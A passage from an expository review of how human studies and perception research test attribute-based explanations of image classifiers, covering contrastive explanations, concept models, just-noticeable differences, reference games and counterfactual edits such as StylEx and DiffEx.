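γ Σ max(gᵢ(x₀) − gᵢ(x), 0) + β Σ |gᵢ(x)| + further terms

The γ part penalizes every attribute whose value falls, so it discourages removals. The β part penalizes the total of all the values, so it discourages unnecessary additions. The other terms reward a change of label and keep the new picture close to the original. A generator network draws the picture, which keeps it looking like a real face.

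These penalties can work against each other. Suppose the value for a fringe falls from 0.8 to 0.5. With γ and β both at 100, the γ penalty rises by 30 and the β penalty falls by 30 because the total is lower, so together they don't discourage the removal. Luss and colleagues list 100 as the setting for both, although they also tried β = 0 for faces. One of their examples removes a fringe, and they acknowledge that the penalties do not strictly enforce the rule of only adding attributes.

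In principle, a viewer can check a missing attribute as easily as a present one. If the explanation is that the man has no makeup, she can look at his face. But the check is less reliable when the attribute is vague, as some of these are. Luss and colleagues trained a small classifier for each of 11 attributes and tested them on 1,000 photographs. The classifiers agreed with the annotations in 93.5 per cent of cases for grey hair but in only 63.7 per cent for an oval face. Two of the five face explanations in their main figure cite the lack of an oval face. When the classifier and the annotation disagree about an attribute that vague, either could be wrong, and a viewer may not be able to tell which by looking.

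### What 200 people rated

Luss and colleagues then asked 200 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, to rate explanations of the face classifier. They restricted the study to people who worked in information technology, whom they considered more likely to use such methods. Each person completed 24 trials with pictures from a set of 76. A trial began with a photograph, a sentence such as "The system thinks the image shows a young male who is smiling," and an explanation. The participant chose one of five answers, from not understanding the explanation to completely understanding which features the system had used. The participant then also saw an explanation from another method and rated how much it improved their understanding.

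One survey of 100 people compared the whole contrastive explanation with LIME and Grad-CAM, two established methods for marking important image regions. The contrastive explanation was rated highest, though Luss and colleagues call the margin slight. The other survey, also of 100 people, showed the pertinent positive and the pertinent negative separately. The pertinent negative accounted for most of the advantage, while the pertinent positive did about as well as Grad-CAM.

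The likely reason, which Luss and colleagues also suggest, is that the pertinent negative came with words. Participants could read "makeup", whereas the other methods showed regions of the face and left participants to work out what they meant. The study therefore cannot separate the benefit of a contrast from the benefit of text. A fairer comparison would have included a written list of the attributes present.

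Participants rated how useful an explanation was and how well they understood the system. They did not have to decide whether the face was oval or predict what the classifier would do with another photograph. Because no question had a right answer, a person could give a false explanation the highest rating. The results are evidence that people like written contrasts, but they do not show whether the statements were true of the pictures.

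### Asking whether the image shows the attribute

A more direct test is to show people a picture and a name, and ask whether the name fits the picture. Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept-Based Interpretable Models*, did this for attributes that nobody had named in advance. Their method starts with a model that represents each attribute by a list of 16 numbers instead of a single value. It then searches these lists for recurring patterns that could stand for narrower attributes. For example, it might find one pattern within "contains vegetables" for pictures with onions and another for those with carrots.

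For the ImageNet photographs, a program also had to name the patterns. For each pattern, it tried 20,000 common English words and chose the one that scored highest on CLIP, a model that measures how well a text fits a picture. These names needed checking because a program had chosen them and the pictures behind one pattern might share nothing that a single word describes.

Twenty participants answered up to 100 questions each. One type of question was "Is [narrower attribute] an example of [broader attribute]?", and the control condition replaced the narrower attribute's name with a random word. The other type was "Does this image show [attribute]?", and the control condition kept the attribute's name but used a random image.

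| Question | Condition | Yes | No | Not sure | The same thing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it an example of the broader attribute? | Name from the method | 60.6% | 27.4% | 4.8% | 7.3% |
| Is it an example of the broader attribute? | Random word | 3.8% | 91.3% | 4.7% | 0.2% |
| Does this image show it? | Image labelled with the attribute | 54.8% | 38.7% | 6.5% | not offered |
| Does this image show it? | Random image | 0.9% | 97.9% | 1.2% | not offered |

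Only the question about images is a visual check. Its result of 54.8 per cent should be compared with how often people said yes to random images, not with the 50 per cent expected from a coin toss, because they were not guessing a hidden answer. People rarely said yes when the label had nothing to do with the picture, so the labels clearly carry information.

Still, for nearly four in ten images, the participant answered that the attribute wasn't there, which is a poor result for labels that are supposed to explain something. The pattern may be sensible but have the wrong name, in which case people would reject nearly all of its images. Or the name may be right, but the pattern may also respond to some unrelated pictures. The study's totals don't separate these two causes. Results for each attribute would show which is more common, which matters because a bad name is much easier to fix than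 a bad pattern.

The random images are also a weak control. ImageNet covers so many classes that a random picture will rarely show a ship, so even pictures chosen by a crude "large vehicle" label would show ships much more often. A harder control would show pictures of other vehicles and ask whether they show ships. The study did not check for omissions either. If the method labels only half of the ship pictures as "ships", people can confirm every label they see without learning that the method missed the other half.

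The participants judged labels that the search for patterns had assigned, and Hill and colleagues then used such labels to train their final model. The study is further limited as evidence about explanations because it tested this kind of training label rather than the attribute values that the trained model reports for a new photograph. Most participants were students, colleagues, friends or relatives of the researchers, though this matters less for recognising a ship than it would for rating a method's usefulness.

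### Judging several images at once

In *Show and Tell*, Benou and Riklin Raviv (2025) asked people a similar question about groups of images. They built a CBM that produces a map of each attribute's location in the image. A language model supplied the attribute names, 370 for CUB and 4,741 for ImageNet.

For each of 20 units of this model, all with attribute names, the researchers took the five test images with the highest values. They asked 25 people to rate, from 1 to 5, whether the images had something in common and whether the name described it. They did the same for 20 units of an ordinary network, using names that a program had given the units after training. The CBM's units received higher ratings on both questions.

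This result is unsurprising, because Benou and Riklin Raviv trained each CBM unit to match its name, while the ordinary network's units had no such training. The choice of images also made the task easier, since the five highest values in a whole test set mark the model's clearest cases. Someone reading an explanation usually has a single photograph, and its value for "striped chest" may be middling. Five clear examples of stripes from other photographs do not establish that the bird in this one has a striped chest.

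Unlike yes-or-no answers, ratings also do not record which images lack the named attribute, so nobody could use them to count how often the model's statements are false. For example, a person who sees stripes in four of the five images might rate the name a 4, which would not show which image lacked stripes.

### Saying where the attribute is

The maps could make a visual check more informative. If the model that detects a striped chest from the reeds also had to mark where it found the stripes, it might mark the reeds, which would give a viewer good reason to distrust the value. Colamonaco and colleagues' stored image parts serve a similar purpose.

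Benou and Riklin Raviv produce the maps by placing a grid of 7 by 7 points over each training picture and making 49 copies, each with a red circle around a different point. CLIP tends to focus on whatever the circle encloses, so its score for "striped chest" should be highest when the circle is on the chest. The CBM then learns to reproduce these scores from the features of an existing network. It condenses each map into one attribute value and computes the label from a weighted sum of these values.

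The map and the label therefore come from the same numbers, which is an advantage over the separate detector that Gulshad and Smeulders used. But the map can mark the chest even when the value came from other parts of the image. CLIP receives the whole image when it scores a circle, so the score can depend on what is outside the circle. A network's features for one location may also depend on the surrounding area.

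Benou and Riklin Raviv compared the maps with hand-drawn outlines in 4,276 ImageNet pictures, without asking people to judge the maps. The maps classified 76.9 per cent of pixels correctly as object or background, compared with 73.0 per cent for the best of six other methods. For this test, however, the researchers trained a version of the model whose attributes were all of the form "an image of a zebra". The result is evidence that the maps can locate whole objects, but the test did not include finer tasks such as finding a striped chest on a bird.

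Another of their examples shows why a map doesn't always help. The model had labelled a picture of traffic lights "parking meter". The researchers found that the model had mostly detected attributes of street signs in the region with the lights. When they raised the values of two other attributes there, "a flashing light" and "the ability to change color", the label changed to "traffic light". A viewer can't confirm from a single photograph that a light can change colour, whichever region the map highlights.

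### Why the annotations are a poor answer key

Comparing the model's attribute values with the dataset's annotations is faster than asking people about every picture. In CUB, however, this comparison can give the wrong model a better score, because Koh and colleagues assigned attributes by species. Later work on CBMs often uses the same procedure, and Hill and colleagues did so in their own CUB experiments.

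Suppose 100 photographs show a species with a striped breast, but the breast is not visible in 20 of them. Model A recognises the species and outputs "striped breast" for all 100. Model B outputs it only for the 80 that show the stripes.

| | Agreement with the annotations | Statements of "striped breast" that a viewer can confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Model B | 80 of 100 | 80 of 80 |

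All of model A's statements match the annotations, while one in five of model B's does not. A visual check of the photograph gives the opposite result, with all of model B's statements correct and one in five of model A's wrong. The annotations describe the species correctly, but an explanation of this photograph should cite what appears in it.

Differences between the sexes also cause difficulty, as hidden body parts do. Gulshad and Smeulders point out that male and female mallards look different, and so do male and female red-breasted mergansers. A single list of attributes for the species cannot describe both sexes well. If 60 per cent of the mallards in a collection had green heads, a majority vote would give every mallard a green head, including the brown females. An average would give every mallard a value of 0.6 for "green head", which is wrong for both sexes.

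Their own model learned from species-level lists, yet its predicted attribute values seem to reflect the difference between the sexes. Given a photograph of a male mallard, the search for a counter-example returned male mergansers, and given a female it returned females. These are only two examples, but the search used nothing except predicted attribute values, so those values must have differed between males and females. Such differences count as errors when compared with the species list, even though they match something a viewer can see.

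The same problem affects AwA2, which also assigns attributes to whole classes. Hill and colleagues' models predicted the supplied attributes for this dataset with an average score of 1.00, after rounding. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen picture with the attribute gets a higher value than one without it, so 1.00 is perfect. One of the attributes is teeth, which can't be seen when an animal's mouth is closed. A model could more plausibly do this well on teeth by recognising the animal than by looking for teeth.

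Hill and colleagues also built a dataset with more reliable labels, using 12,000 computer-drawn kitchens that each contain the ingredients for one of ten recipes. The drawing program records which pixels each ingredient occupies, so it can distinguish a visible onion from one hidden behind a saucepan. Their model's average score for the supplied attributes was 0.91 on these pictures. The score may have dropped from 1.00 simply because a cluttered kitchen is harder to interpret than a photograph of an animal. But the ingredients also vary between pictures of the same recipe, so a model that recognises only the recipe cannot infer all of them.

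## Perception experiments: how large a difference people can see

An explanation may distinguish a marsh finch from a hill finch by the stripes on its chest, but a viewer can confirm this only if she can see a difference between the two chests. Psychologists have measured how large a difference must be for people to notice it since the nineteenth century. They call the smallest difference that people detect at a stated rate a *just noticeable difference* (JND). *A Survey of Perception-Based Visualization Studies by Task* (Quadri and Rosen, 2021) gives 50 per cent as the usual rate, though researchers also use others. The rate has to be stated because a difference must be larger for people to detect it 75 per cent of the time than 50 per cent.

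Under *Weber's law*, the just-noticeable difference (JND) is a fixed proportion k of the starting amount X, or JND = kX. If k is 0.04 for the length of a bird's tail, the JND is 2 mm for a 50 mm tail and 4 mm for a 100 mm tail. People would notice an extra 3 mm on the short tail more often than not, but would usually miss it on the long one.

For very weak stimuli, kX shrinks towards zero, but people still can't detect arbitrarily small differences. *Just Noticeable Difference Modeling for Deep Visual Features* (2026) gives a more general form that adds a constant for such cases, JND = kX + c.

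### Simple marks on a white background

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Channel Effectiveness*, measured how well 150 people recruited online could distinguish simple marks. In each trial, participants saw two marks side by side that differed by at most 10 per cent in one property, and answered "same" or "different". Six properties were tested. For each one, 105 participants made 10 judgements and the other 45 made 32, giving about 2,500 judgements per property.

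| Property | How the JND changed along the scale |
|---|---|
| Saturation (grey to pure red) | Rose in proportion to the value, as Weber's law predicts |
| Curvature | Rose in proportion until the arc was nearly a semicircle |
| Luminance (black to white) | Stayed nearly constant, then fell steeply close to white |
| Length | Fell sharply as the line approached its maximum length |
| Area | Fell gradually towards the smallest squares and steeply towards the largest |
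| Tilt | Was small near horizontal and vertical, and larger in between |

Only saturation followed Weber's law over the whole scale. To describe all six properties, Lee and colleagues fitted a longer formula:

JND = w · x/M + 1 / (1/(a·x) + 1/(b·(M − x))) + c

Here x is the value, M is the top of the scale and the other letters are fitted numbers. The first term grows in proportion to x, as in Weber's law. The middle term is zero at both ends of the scale and positive in between, so the JND can shrink near either end. Lee and colleagues think people use the ends as references, for example by comparing a line that nearly fills the frame with the frame itself.

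Ranked by how small a difference people could detect, the properties also changed order along the scale. People were most sensitive to differences in area and length at low values, and to differences in luminance near the top of the scale. A rule such as "people can see a difference of 5 per cent" would therefore be wrong for many combinations of property and value.

Some of these results may reflect the experiment's design. The marks never differed by more than 10 per cent of the starting value, so at a length of 20 no measured JND could exceed 2. This limit rises with length, which could explain part of the rise in the JND. The thresholds also come from the raw share of "same" answers, so a person who readily answers "different" will look more sensitive than a cautious one.

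A bill's length or a belly's redness is fairly close to these stimuli, but in a photograph the bill appears at some angle and in some light, and the two birds differ in many other ways. In another test, Lee and colleagues asked 105 people to estimate the tilt of a line. When the line's curvature also varied, the typical error rose from roughly 9 to 15 per cent of the scale, but length estimates barely changed when the line's colour varied. Participants estimated amounts rather than detecting differences, but the tilt result is a reason for caution about applying thresholds for isolated marks to birds.

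Quadri and Rosen describe a trade-off between controlling an experiment and making it resemble real use. They also found that the perception studies they surveyed had rarely been replicated. *Automated Perceptually-Motivated Assessment of Photographic Consistency in Paired Clinical Photographs* (2026) comes closer to real images, with just-noticeable differences fitted for pairs of medical photographs. These differences were about 4.9 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255 and about 2.6 on a standard measure of colour difference. They are useful for judging whether two photographs match in brightness and colour, which is still much simpler than judging whether one chest is more striped than another.

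### Ranking photographs by an attribute

An experimenter can lengthen a line in equal steps until people notice the difference, but can't make a shoe look "sportier" in equal steps. Researchers can still ask people which of two shoes looks sportier. *Relative attributes*, which computer-vision researchers introduced in 2011, build on such comparisons. A model scores each image by how strongly it shows an attribute relative to other images, rather than recording the attribute as present or absent.

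The simplest version computes the score as a weighted sum, R(x) = w · x, where x is a list of numbers that describes the image. The weights w come from pairs that people have compared. If people saw more of the attribute in image i than in image j, training pushes R(xᵢ) − R(xⱼ) to be at least 1. If they saw no difference, it pushes the gap between the two scores towards 0. No set of weights satisfies every pair, so the method minimises

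½‖w‖² + C(Σξ² + Σγ²)

where ξ is the amount by which an ordered pair falls short of the required gap, γ is the gap that remains in an equal pair, and C sets how heavily these errors count.

Two different images almost never get the same score, so the model almost always ranks one above the other, even if people can't tell which shows more of the attribute. In *Just Noticeable Differences in Visual Attributes*, Yu and Grauman (2015) therefore tried to predict which pairs people can order. They note that in earlier work on fashion, judges saw no difference in 40 per cent of comparisons.

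### Pairs that people could not order

Yu and Grauman used existing judgements of pairs of photographs, either of shoes from catalogues or of faces. Five people had judged each pair. The shoe attributes were open, pointy, sporty and comfortable. Yu and Grauman counted a pair of shoes as ordered if all five people agreed on which shoe had more of the attribute and were highly confident. They counted it as indistinguishable if the pair had already been selected as a subtle comparison, only three or four people agreed, and their confidence was medium.

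The faces had ten attributes, such as smiling and dark hair. A pair counted as ordered if at least four people gave the same answer, "more" or "less". It counted as indistinguishable if at least four said "equal", or if "more" and "less" received the same number of votes.

These rules left 4,778 of 12,000 shoe pairs and 5,543 of 10,000 face pairs. The strict selection makes the labels more reliable, but it also makes the task easier by removing many pairs on which people partly disagreed. An explanation for an ordinary photograph could easily involve a difference that people would partly disagree about.

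In these labels, disagreement also counts as a failure to see a difference. Two people may both see that one shoe has a thicker sole and still disagree about which shoe is more comfortable. Yu and Grauman acknowledge that they use the term JND only as an analogy. Their labels don't show how often people detect a difference of a given size, because nobody varied the size.

### Why one threshold on the score gap fails

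A single threshold on the score gap can predict whether people can order a pair only if a given gap is equally visible across the whole range of scores. Such a threshold, ε, would class a pair as indistinguishable if |R(xₘ) − R(xₙ)| ≤ ε. Suppose that a gap of 0.5 separates a closed mouth from a slight smile and also separates two broad grins. If people can order the first pair but not the second, every choice of ε gets one of the pairs wrong.

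Yu and Grauman expect people's ability to see differences in an attribute to vary, as it does with colour. On a standard colour chart, the colours that people can't distinguish from a given colour form an ellipse, and these ellipses differ greatly in size and direction across the chart.

Their own method takes the surroundings of each pair into account:

1. Train the ranking function R on the labelled pairs.
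2. Collect the score gaps of the ordered pairs and those of the indistinguishable pairs, and smooth each collection into a curve. The curves show how common a gap of any given size is in each group.
3. For a new pair, find the K labelled pairs whose images most resemble the two new ones, and count how many of them people could order.
4. Combine the results of steps 2 and 3 by Bayes' rule, P(D | pair) ∝ P(gap | D) · P(D), where D states whether people can tell the two images apart.

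With invented numbers, two pairs with the same score gap can get different answers:

| | Pair A | Pair B |
|---|---|---|
| Score gap | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Height of the curve for ordered pairs at this gap | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Height of the curve for indistinguishable pairs | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Similar pairs that people could order | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Weight for "people can tell them apart" | 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 | 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 |
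| Weight for "people cannot" | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 |
| Probability that people can tell them apart | 73% | 22% |

The curves' support for "people can tell them apart" need not rise as the gap grows, so the method can treat a smaller gap as easier to see than a larger one.

### Results on shoes and faces

Yu and Grauman compared the methods by F1 score, which combines the share of a method's detections that are correct with the share of the true cases it detects. A perfect method scores 100.

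| Method | Shoes | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Local Bayesian method | 63.8 | 74.0 |
| One threshold on the score gap | 60.1 | 63.5 |
| Clusters of similar scores | 58.7 | 59.1 |
| Classifier using only the score gap | 45.6 | 63.0 |
| Classifier using the descriptions of both images | 46.9 | 60.4 |

The advantage over a single threshold is clear for faces. The evidence for shoes is weak, because the advantage is 3.6 points and the two scores had standard deviations of 3.0 and 1.9. The local method did slightly worse than another method on "comfortable", which Yu and Grauman suspect is too subjective for reliable labels, and on "young", which depends on many subtle cues at once.

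Another of their measures, which is easier to relate to explanations, compares a pair of images that people could order with a pair that they could not. For faces, the pair people could order had the larger score gap only 61 per cent of the time, where chance would give 50 per cent. For shoes, it did so 76 per cent of the time. The local method ranked the two pairs correctly 79 per cent of the time for faces and 82 per cent for shoes.

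The 61 per cent partly reflects how the researchers pooled the ten face attributes. The classifier that used only the score gap reached 71 per cent. For any one attribute, such a classifier should rank pairs in the same order as the gap does, so it probably did better by putting the attributes on a common scale. A gap of 0.5 in "smiling" may therefore look larger or smaller than a gap of 0.5 in "big eyes". This is a problem for any explanation that chooses which attribute to cite by comparing raw gaps.

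A single threshold may have failed because people's sensitivity varies from one kind of image to another, or because the model gives some images the wrong score. Yu and Grauman think both contribute, but the experiment can't separate the two causes. Either way, the score gap is an unreliable guide to what someone reading an explanation will see.

### The difference people notice first

Even when a difference is visible, people may notice another one instead. Chen and Grauman (2018), in *Compare and Contrast*, showed people two images and a list of ten attributes, and asked which attribute differed most noticeably. Seven annotators each chose one attribute per pair, and the most frequent choice became the label. They labeled 4,990 pairs of shoes and 1,463 pairs of faces this way.

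At least three of the seven annotators chose the same attribute for 77 per cent of the shoe pairs and 87 per cent of the face pairs. Chen and Grauman call this a high level of agreement. If everyone chose at random from ten equally likely attributes, this would happen for about 25 per cent of pairs, so the annotators agreed far more often than chance would predict. But three of seven is a minority, and the annotators chose an average of 3.8 different attributes between them for each pair of shoes, so for many pairs people disagree about which difference is most noticeable.

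Chen and Grauman then tested the prediction that people will choose the attribute with the largest score gap. They standardised the scores so that gaps in different attributes were comparable, and compared this rule with a model trained on the annotators' choices. The model used the average score and the score gap of the two images for each attribute. It beat every alternative, including the largest-gap rule, and its margin over the strongest one was roughly 20 to 22 per cent on shoes and 6 to 15 per cent on faces.

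Errors in the scores can't fully explain the rule's poor performance, because the trained model used the same scores. The size of the gap in one attribute doesn't account for what else is in the pictures. In one of their examples, two pairs of faces differed in how dark the hair was, but hair was the most noticeable difference in only one pair. An attribute can stand out because little else differs, or because it is unusual. Suppose two finches differ by 1.8 standard deviations in tail length and by 1.2 in head redness. People might still mention the head first if red heads are rare or the tails are harder to compare.

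Lee and colleagues also found that people's skill at noticing a difference in an attribute did not match their skill at estimating that attribute. When 20 simple marks appeared for a tenth of a second, people were best at detecting whether one differed from the rest in area, although they were poor at estimating area. They were good at estimating length but only moderately good at spotting a mark of a different length.

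The annotators' choices are limited evidence of what people can check by eye, because each person named only one difference. An attribute that nobody chose may still be easy to confirm once an explanation mentions it. The finding is more useful for deciding which true statement to put first. In another test by Chen and Grauman, seven judges compared two descriptions of each pair of images. One listed the three differences that the model predicted people would notice most, and the other listed three randomly chosen true differences. The judges preferred the predicted differences for 69 per cent of shoe pairs and 61 per cent of face pairs. They judged which description was more natural and appropriate, but did not check whether the statements were true.

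### Picking one image out of two

A *reference game* tests whether a description distinguishes two images. A speaker describes one of them, and a listener has to pick it out from the description alone. In *Reasoning about Fine-grained Attribute Phrases using Reference Games*, Su, Wu and colleagues (2017) asked people to list five differences between photographs of two aeroplanes, such as "round nose" versus "pointy nose". Human listeners given these phrases picked the right plane almost every time.

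The researchers then trained two networks to act as speakers. One received only the plane it had to describe, and the other received both planes. For 100 pairs of photographs, three people read each generated phrase and chose the left plane, the right plane or "not sure". A phrase counted as successful if at least two of them chose the plane it was meant to describe.

| Speaker | Correct, using its top phrase | Correct, after a listener network chose the phrase |
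|---|---|---|
| Received one plane | 68% | 94% |
| Received both planes | 82% | 95% |

The speaker that received one plane often produced phrases that were true of both planes. For example, "white" does not distinguish two white planes. For the last column, a separate network scored ten candidate phrases by how well each identified the plane, and people read the highest-scoring one. Much of the difficulty was therefore in choosing a suitable phrase from those the speaker had already produced.

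Attribute-based explanations can have the same weakness. If both kinds of finch have white throats, the explanation "marsh finch, because the throat is white" wouldn't help a listener with one photograph of each tell which is the marsh finch. A reference game would expose this, unlike a yes-or-no question about a single photograph.

A listener can also succeed when the statement is false. If neither bird has a red head but one head is slightly redder, "red head" still suggests which bird the speaker means. Su and colleagues' listener networks similarly accepted "concrete" for yellowish grass when the grass in the other picture was green, though people tended to find that description unclear. A reference game measures whether a difference is large enough to identify an image, so it complements the visual check but can't replace it.

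The order in which people listed differences also mattered. A listener network picked the right plane for 92 per cent of the phrases people listed first and 82 per cent of those listed fifth. This fits Chen and Grauman's idea that people mention the most noticeable difference first. Su and colleagues suggest another possible explanation, that the first phrases were more common in the network's training data.

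For some words, no difference between images is reliably visible. In *Automatic Attribute Discovery with Neural Activations* (2016), Vittayakorn, Umeda and colleagues tested 100 common words from clothing advertisements. For each word they showed people 50 pairs of pictures, one from an advertisement containing the word and one from an advertisement without it. Five people chose the picture that fitted the word better, or neither. People agreed with the advertisements most on words such as "pink", "red" and "floral", and least on words such as "additional", "free" and "possible", which don't describe appearance. But sellers chose the words, so low agreement may also mean that they carelessly used a word that does describe something visible.

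### From visible differences to explanations

A difference too small for a person to see can change a classifier's label. In the invented finch classifier from earlier, the value for a red head has a weight of −3.0. Suppose a photograph's weighted sum is 0.10, just high enough for "marsh finch". If the value for a red head rises from 0.20 to 0.24, the sum falls by 0.12 and the label becomes "hill finch". A viewer comparing two photographs that differ only in that value would probably see identical heads, and could not confirm the explanation that one head is redder.

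*Just Noticeable Difference Modeling for Deep Visual Features* defines a threshold for a network much as psychologists define one for people. It is the largest change to the numbers inside the network that doesn't harm its performance on its task. This threshold depends on the network and the task, so there is no reason to expect it to match the smallest difference people can see. Multimodal language models, which take both images and text, can't simply replace human viewers either. *Just Noticeable Difference for Large Multimodal Models* (2025) found that their thresholds differ from people's for some kinds of change and that they are far worse at perceiving detail.

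A large gap in attribute values can also be invisible, as with the pixel-level perturbations described earlier. Even for ordinary photographs, the size of a gap depends on the scale. Many networks turn an internal score s into a value between 0 and 1 with the formula 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ). When s rises from −1 to 1, the value rises from 0.27 to 0.73, but when s rises from 4 to 6, the value rises only from 0.982 to 0.998. The score rises by 2 both times, but an explanation based on values would show a gap of 0.46 in the first case and 0.02 in the second, and neither gap measures how different the two birds look to a viewer.

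These findings suggest that people will verify an attribute statement more accurately when the visible difference is larger, but no published study appears to have tested this directly by varying the attribute difference within an explanation. Yu and Grauman's participants compared shoes and faces without an explanation, and Lee and colleagues' participants compared isolated marks.

The nearest evidence comes from Sixt and colleagues, whose participants judged which properties of computer-drawn animals a classifier used. People who saw counterfactual images made more errors about the background than people who saw a simpler baseline explanation. To investigate, the researchers used a network to estimate how much each attribute changed across the edited images. But the editing method determined the sizes of these changes, which the researchers did not vary independently. An attribute that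 changed little may also have been harder to recognise for other reasons, so the study can't establish how large a change must be for people to see it.

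## Edited images: can people name the attribute that changed?

Two photographs of finches differ in pose, light and background as well as plumage, so a viewer comparing them may not find the difference that an explanation is based on. A counterfactual image makes the comparison easier because it is an edited copy of the original photograph. If the edit changes only the stripes on the chest, and the classifier's label changes too, the viewer can look for the difference between the two pictures. The viewer has to name the attribute, and researchers can test the explanation by asking several people what changed and comparing their answers.

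To name the attribute that changed, a viewer needs to see one attribute change at a time. The perturbed photographs that Gulshad and Smeulders used would not work, because the bird looks the same before and after. A photograph of another bird would not work either, because almost everything in it is different.

### StylEx: a generator trained with the classifier

*Explaining in Style* (Lang, Gandelsman and colleagues, 2021) presented StylEx, a method that finds such changes without a prepared list of attributes. It builds on StyleGAN2, a network that generates realistic pictures from a list of numbers called *style coordinates*. Changing one coordinate often changes one visible property, such as the width of a cat's pupils.

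A generator that learns from photographs alone may not reproduce the details that a particular classifier depends on. When Lang and colleagues trained one this way on scans of the retina, every scan it produced was a healthy one. Nobody could have used those scans to find out what the classifier treats as a sign of disease. StylEx therefore brings the classifier into the generator's training:

1. An encoder turns a photograph x into a list of numbers.
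2. The method adds the classifier's output, C(x), to this list and computes the style coordinates from both.
3. The generator draws a copy, x′, from the style coordinates.
4. Training adjusts the encoder and the generator so that the copy looks realistic, resembles the original and gets a similar output from the classifier.

For the last requirement, training penalises the sum of C(x′) · log(C(x′)/C(x)) over the classes. This sum is zero when the classifier gives the copy and the original the same probabilities, and it grows as the probabilities diverge.

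The next task is to find the coordinates that matter to the classifier. Suppose the classifier separates cats from dogs, and the question is what makes a picture look more like a dog to it. The search works as follows:

1. Take a set of pictures that the classifier labels "cat".
2. Raise and lower each style coordinate in turn, and record how much the score for "dog" changes in each picture.
3. Average these changes over the pictures. Discard a coordinate if raising it and lowering it both increase the score.
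4. Keep the coordinate and direction with the largest average effect. Remove the pictures in which this one edit raised the score by more than a set threshold.
5. Repeat with the remaining pictures until none are left or the list of attributes is long enough.

Because step 4 removes pictures, each new attribute has to explain pictures that the earlier ones did not. For a single photograph, the method can instead rank the attributes by their effect on it, or combine edits until the label changes. In one example with a classifier of perceived age, the five attributes with the largest effect on one face were not the five with the largest average effect.

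The result is a set of before-and-after pictures, with no names for the attributes that changed. On the website for *Explaining in Style*, each attribute has a knob, and visitors work out what the attribute is by turning the knob and watching the picture change.

### What the StylEx participants matched and named

Lang and colleagues tested the edits in two ways. One was a matching task in which participants saw four animations, each showing a picture change as one coordinate moved. The two on the left came from the same coordinate. Of the two on the right, one came from that coordinate and one from another, and participants had to pick the match. Guessing would succeed half the time. For comparison, participants did the same task with coordinates chosen by an earlier method of Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman, which uses an ordinary StyleGAN2 and picks the coordinates whose values differ most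 between the two labels.

| Classifier | Correct matches, StylEx | Correct matches, earlier method | Pictures whose label changed after up to ten StylEx edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived gender | 96.0% | 78.3% | 83.2% |
| Perceived age | 98.3% | 85.0% | 93.9% |
| Healthy or sick leaves | 91.6% | 91.0% | 91.2% |
| Cats or dogs | 93.3% | 65.0% | 25.0% |

For leaves, people matched the two methods' edits equally well, but up to ten edits from the earlier method changed the label of only 14.6 per cent of the pictures. For cats and dogs, people easily recognised StylEx's edits, but those edits had little effect on the classifier. Lang and colleagues needed 40 attributes to change the label of 94 per cent of these pictures, and few people would study 40 changes to one picture.

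People can also match animations correctly without being able to say what changed. If one coordinate always added glasses and grey hair together, people could match its animations perfectly without knowing which of the two affected the classifier. Movement attracts attention, so people might do worse with still pictures.

A different group of participants watched four animations of one coordinate and described the most prominent change in one to four words. This part covered only the face and pet classifiers, since most people can describe faces and pets. Everyone used the word "glasses" for the coordinate with the largest effect on perceived age. The descriptions all shared at least one word for all but one of the StylEx coordinates, but for fewer than half of the earlier method's coordinates.

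Sharing a word is a loose standard, though, because "hair colour" and "hair length" share one but name different attributes. People were also asked to name only one change, so someone who saw glasses appear and the skin wrinkle might write only "glasses". The agreement is good evidence that each edit had an obvious main change, but it doesn't show whether the edit changed anything else.

An independent team later rebuilt StylEx because the training code was missing, and tested it on smaller pictures with 54 participants. *[Re] Explaining in Style* reports that the results support the original claims. The team also found that the more attributes an edit changed, the less the generated pictures resembled real photographs on a standard statistical measure. This is a further problem for cats and dogs, where changing the label often takes many edits.

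### DiffEx: edits that start from a name

StylEx needs a new generator for each classifier, and a person has to name every attribute it finds. *Explaining in Diffusion* (Kazimi, Allada and Yanardag, 2024) introduces DiffEx, which avoids both requirements. DiffEx starts with attribute names and then makes the edits. It uses a text-to-image diffusion model, a network that produces a picture from a written description by gradually removing random noise. The network can also edit an existing photograph to add "glasses" or change "beak colour".

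1. GPT-4, a language model that also accepts pictures, receives a few examples and lists attributes in a hierarchy. Under "beard", for instance, it lists narrower attributes such as "goatee".
2. The diffusion model edits N sample pictures to introduce each of the broadest attributes.
3. The method averages the classifier's score over the edited pictures, f(s) = (1/N) Σ C(g(xᵢ, s)), where g(xᵢ, s) is picture i after the edit for attribute s.
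4. It keeps a fixed number of the highest-scoring attributes and tries their narrower versions. A narrower version stays on the list only if it scores higher than the broader one.
5. It continues down the hierarchy until no narrower version raises the score.

This saves a lot of computation, but the search can miss a narrow attribute whose broader category has little effect. If a classifier responded to goatees but not to beards in general, the search might drop "beard" before trying "goatee". It also can't find an attribute that GPT-4 left off the list, a limitation Kazimi and colleagues acknowledge, especially for specialised subjects.

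A study of 35 people and eight bird attributes compared DiffEx with StylEx and the heatmap method Grad-CAM. Participants saw an original picture, an edited one and a third that presented the explanation. The third was the edited picture with a heatmap for Grad-CAM, the edited picture alone for StylEx, and the edited picture with the attribute's name for DiffEx. Participants then chose the attribute the explanation showed from four options, so guessing would succeed 25 per cent of the time.

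| Attribute | Grad-CAM | StylEx | DiffEx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feather texture | 35% | 82% | 91% |
| Crest | 36% | 68% | 88% |
| Beak colour | 65% | 68% | 82% |
| Colour of the upper parts | 76% | 65% | 88% |
| Average of all eight | 53% | 76.5% | 88.4% |

Participants who saw DiffEx explanations could read the answer, so the printed name alone could account for the 12-point lead over StylEx. More surprisingly, they still chose another attribute about 12 per cent of the time. Some may have been careless, and others may have seen a change that didn't fit the name. The StylEx figure is the better estimate of how often people recognise a visible change, although picking from four options is easier than coming up with a word for the change.

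The low heatmap score for feather texture fits the weakness described earlier, since texture and colour occupy the same pixels. People did best on "colour of the upper parts", where the highlighted region strongly hints at the answer.

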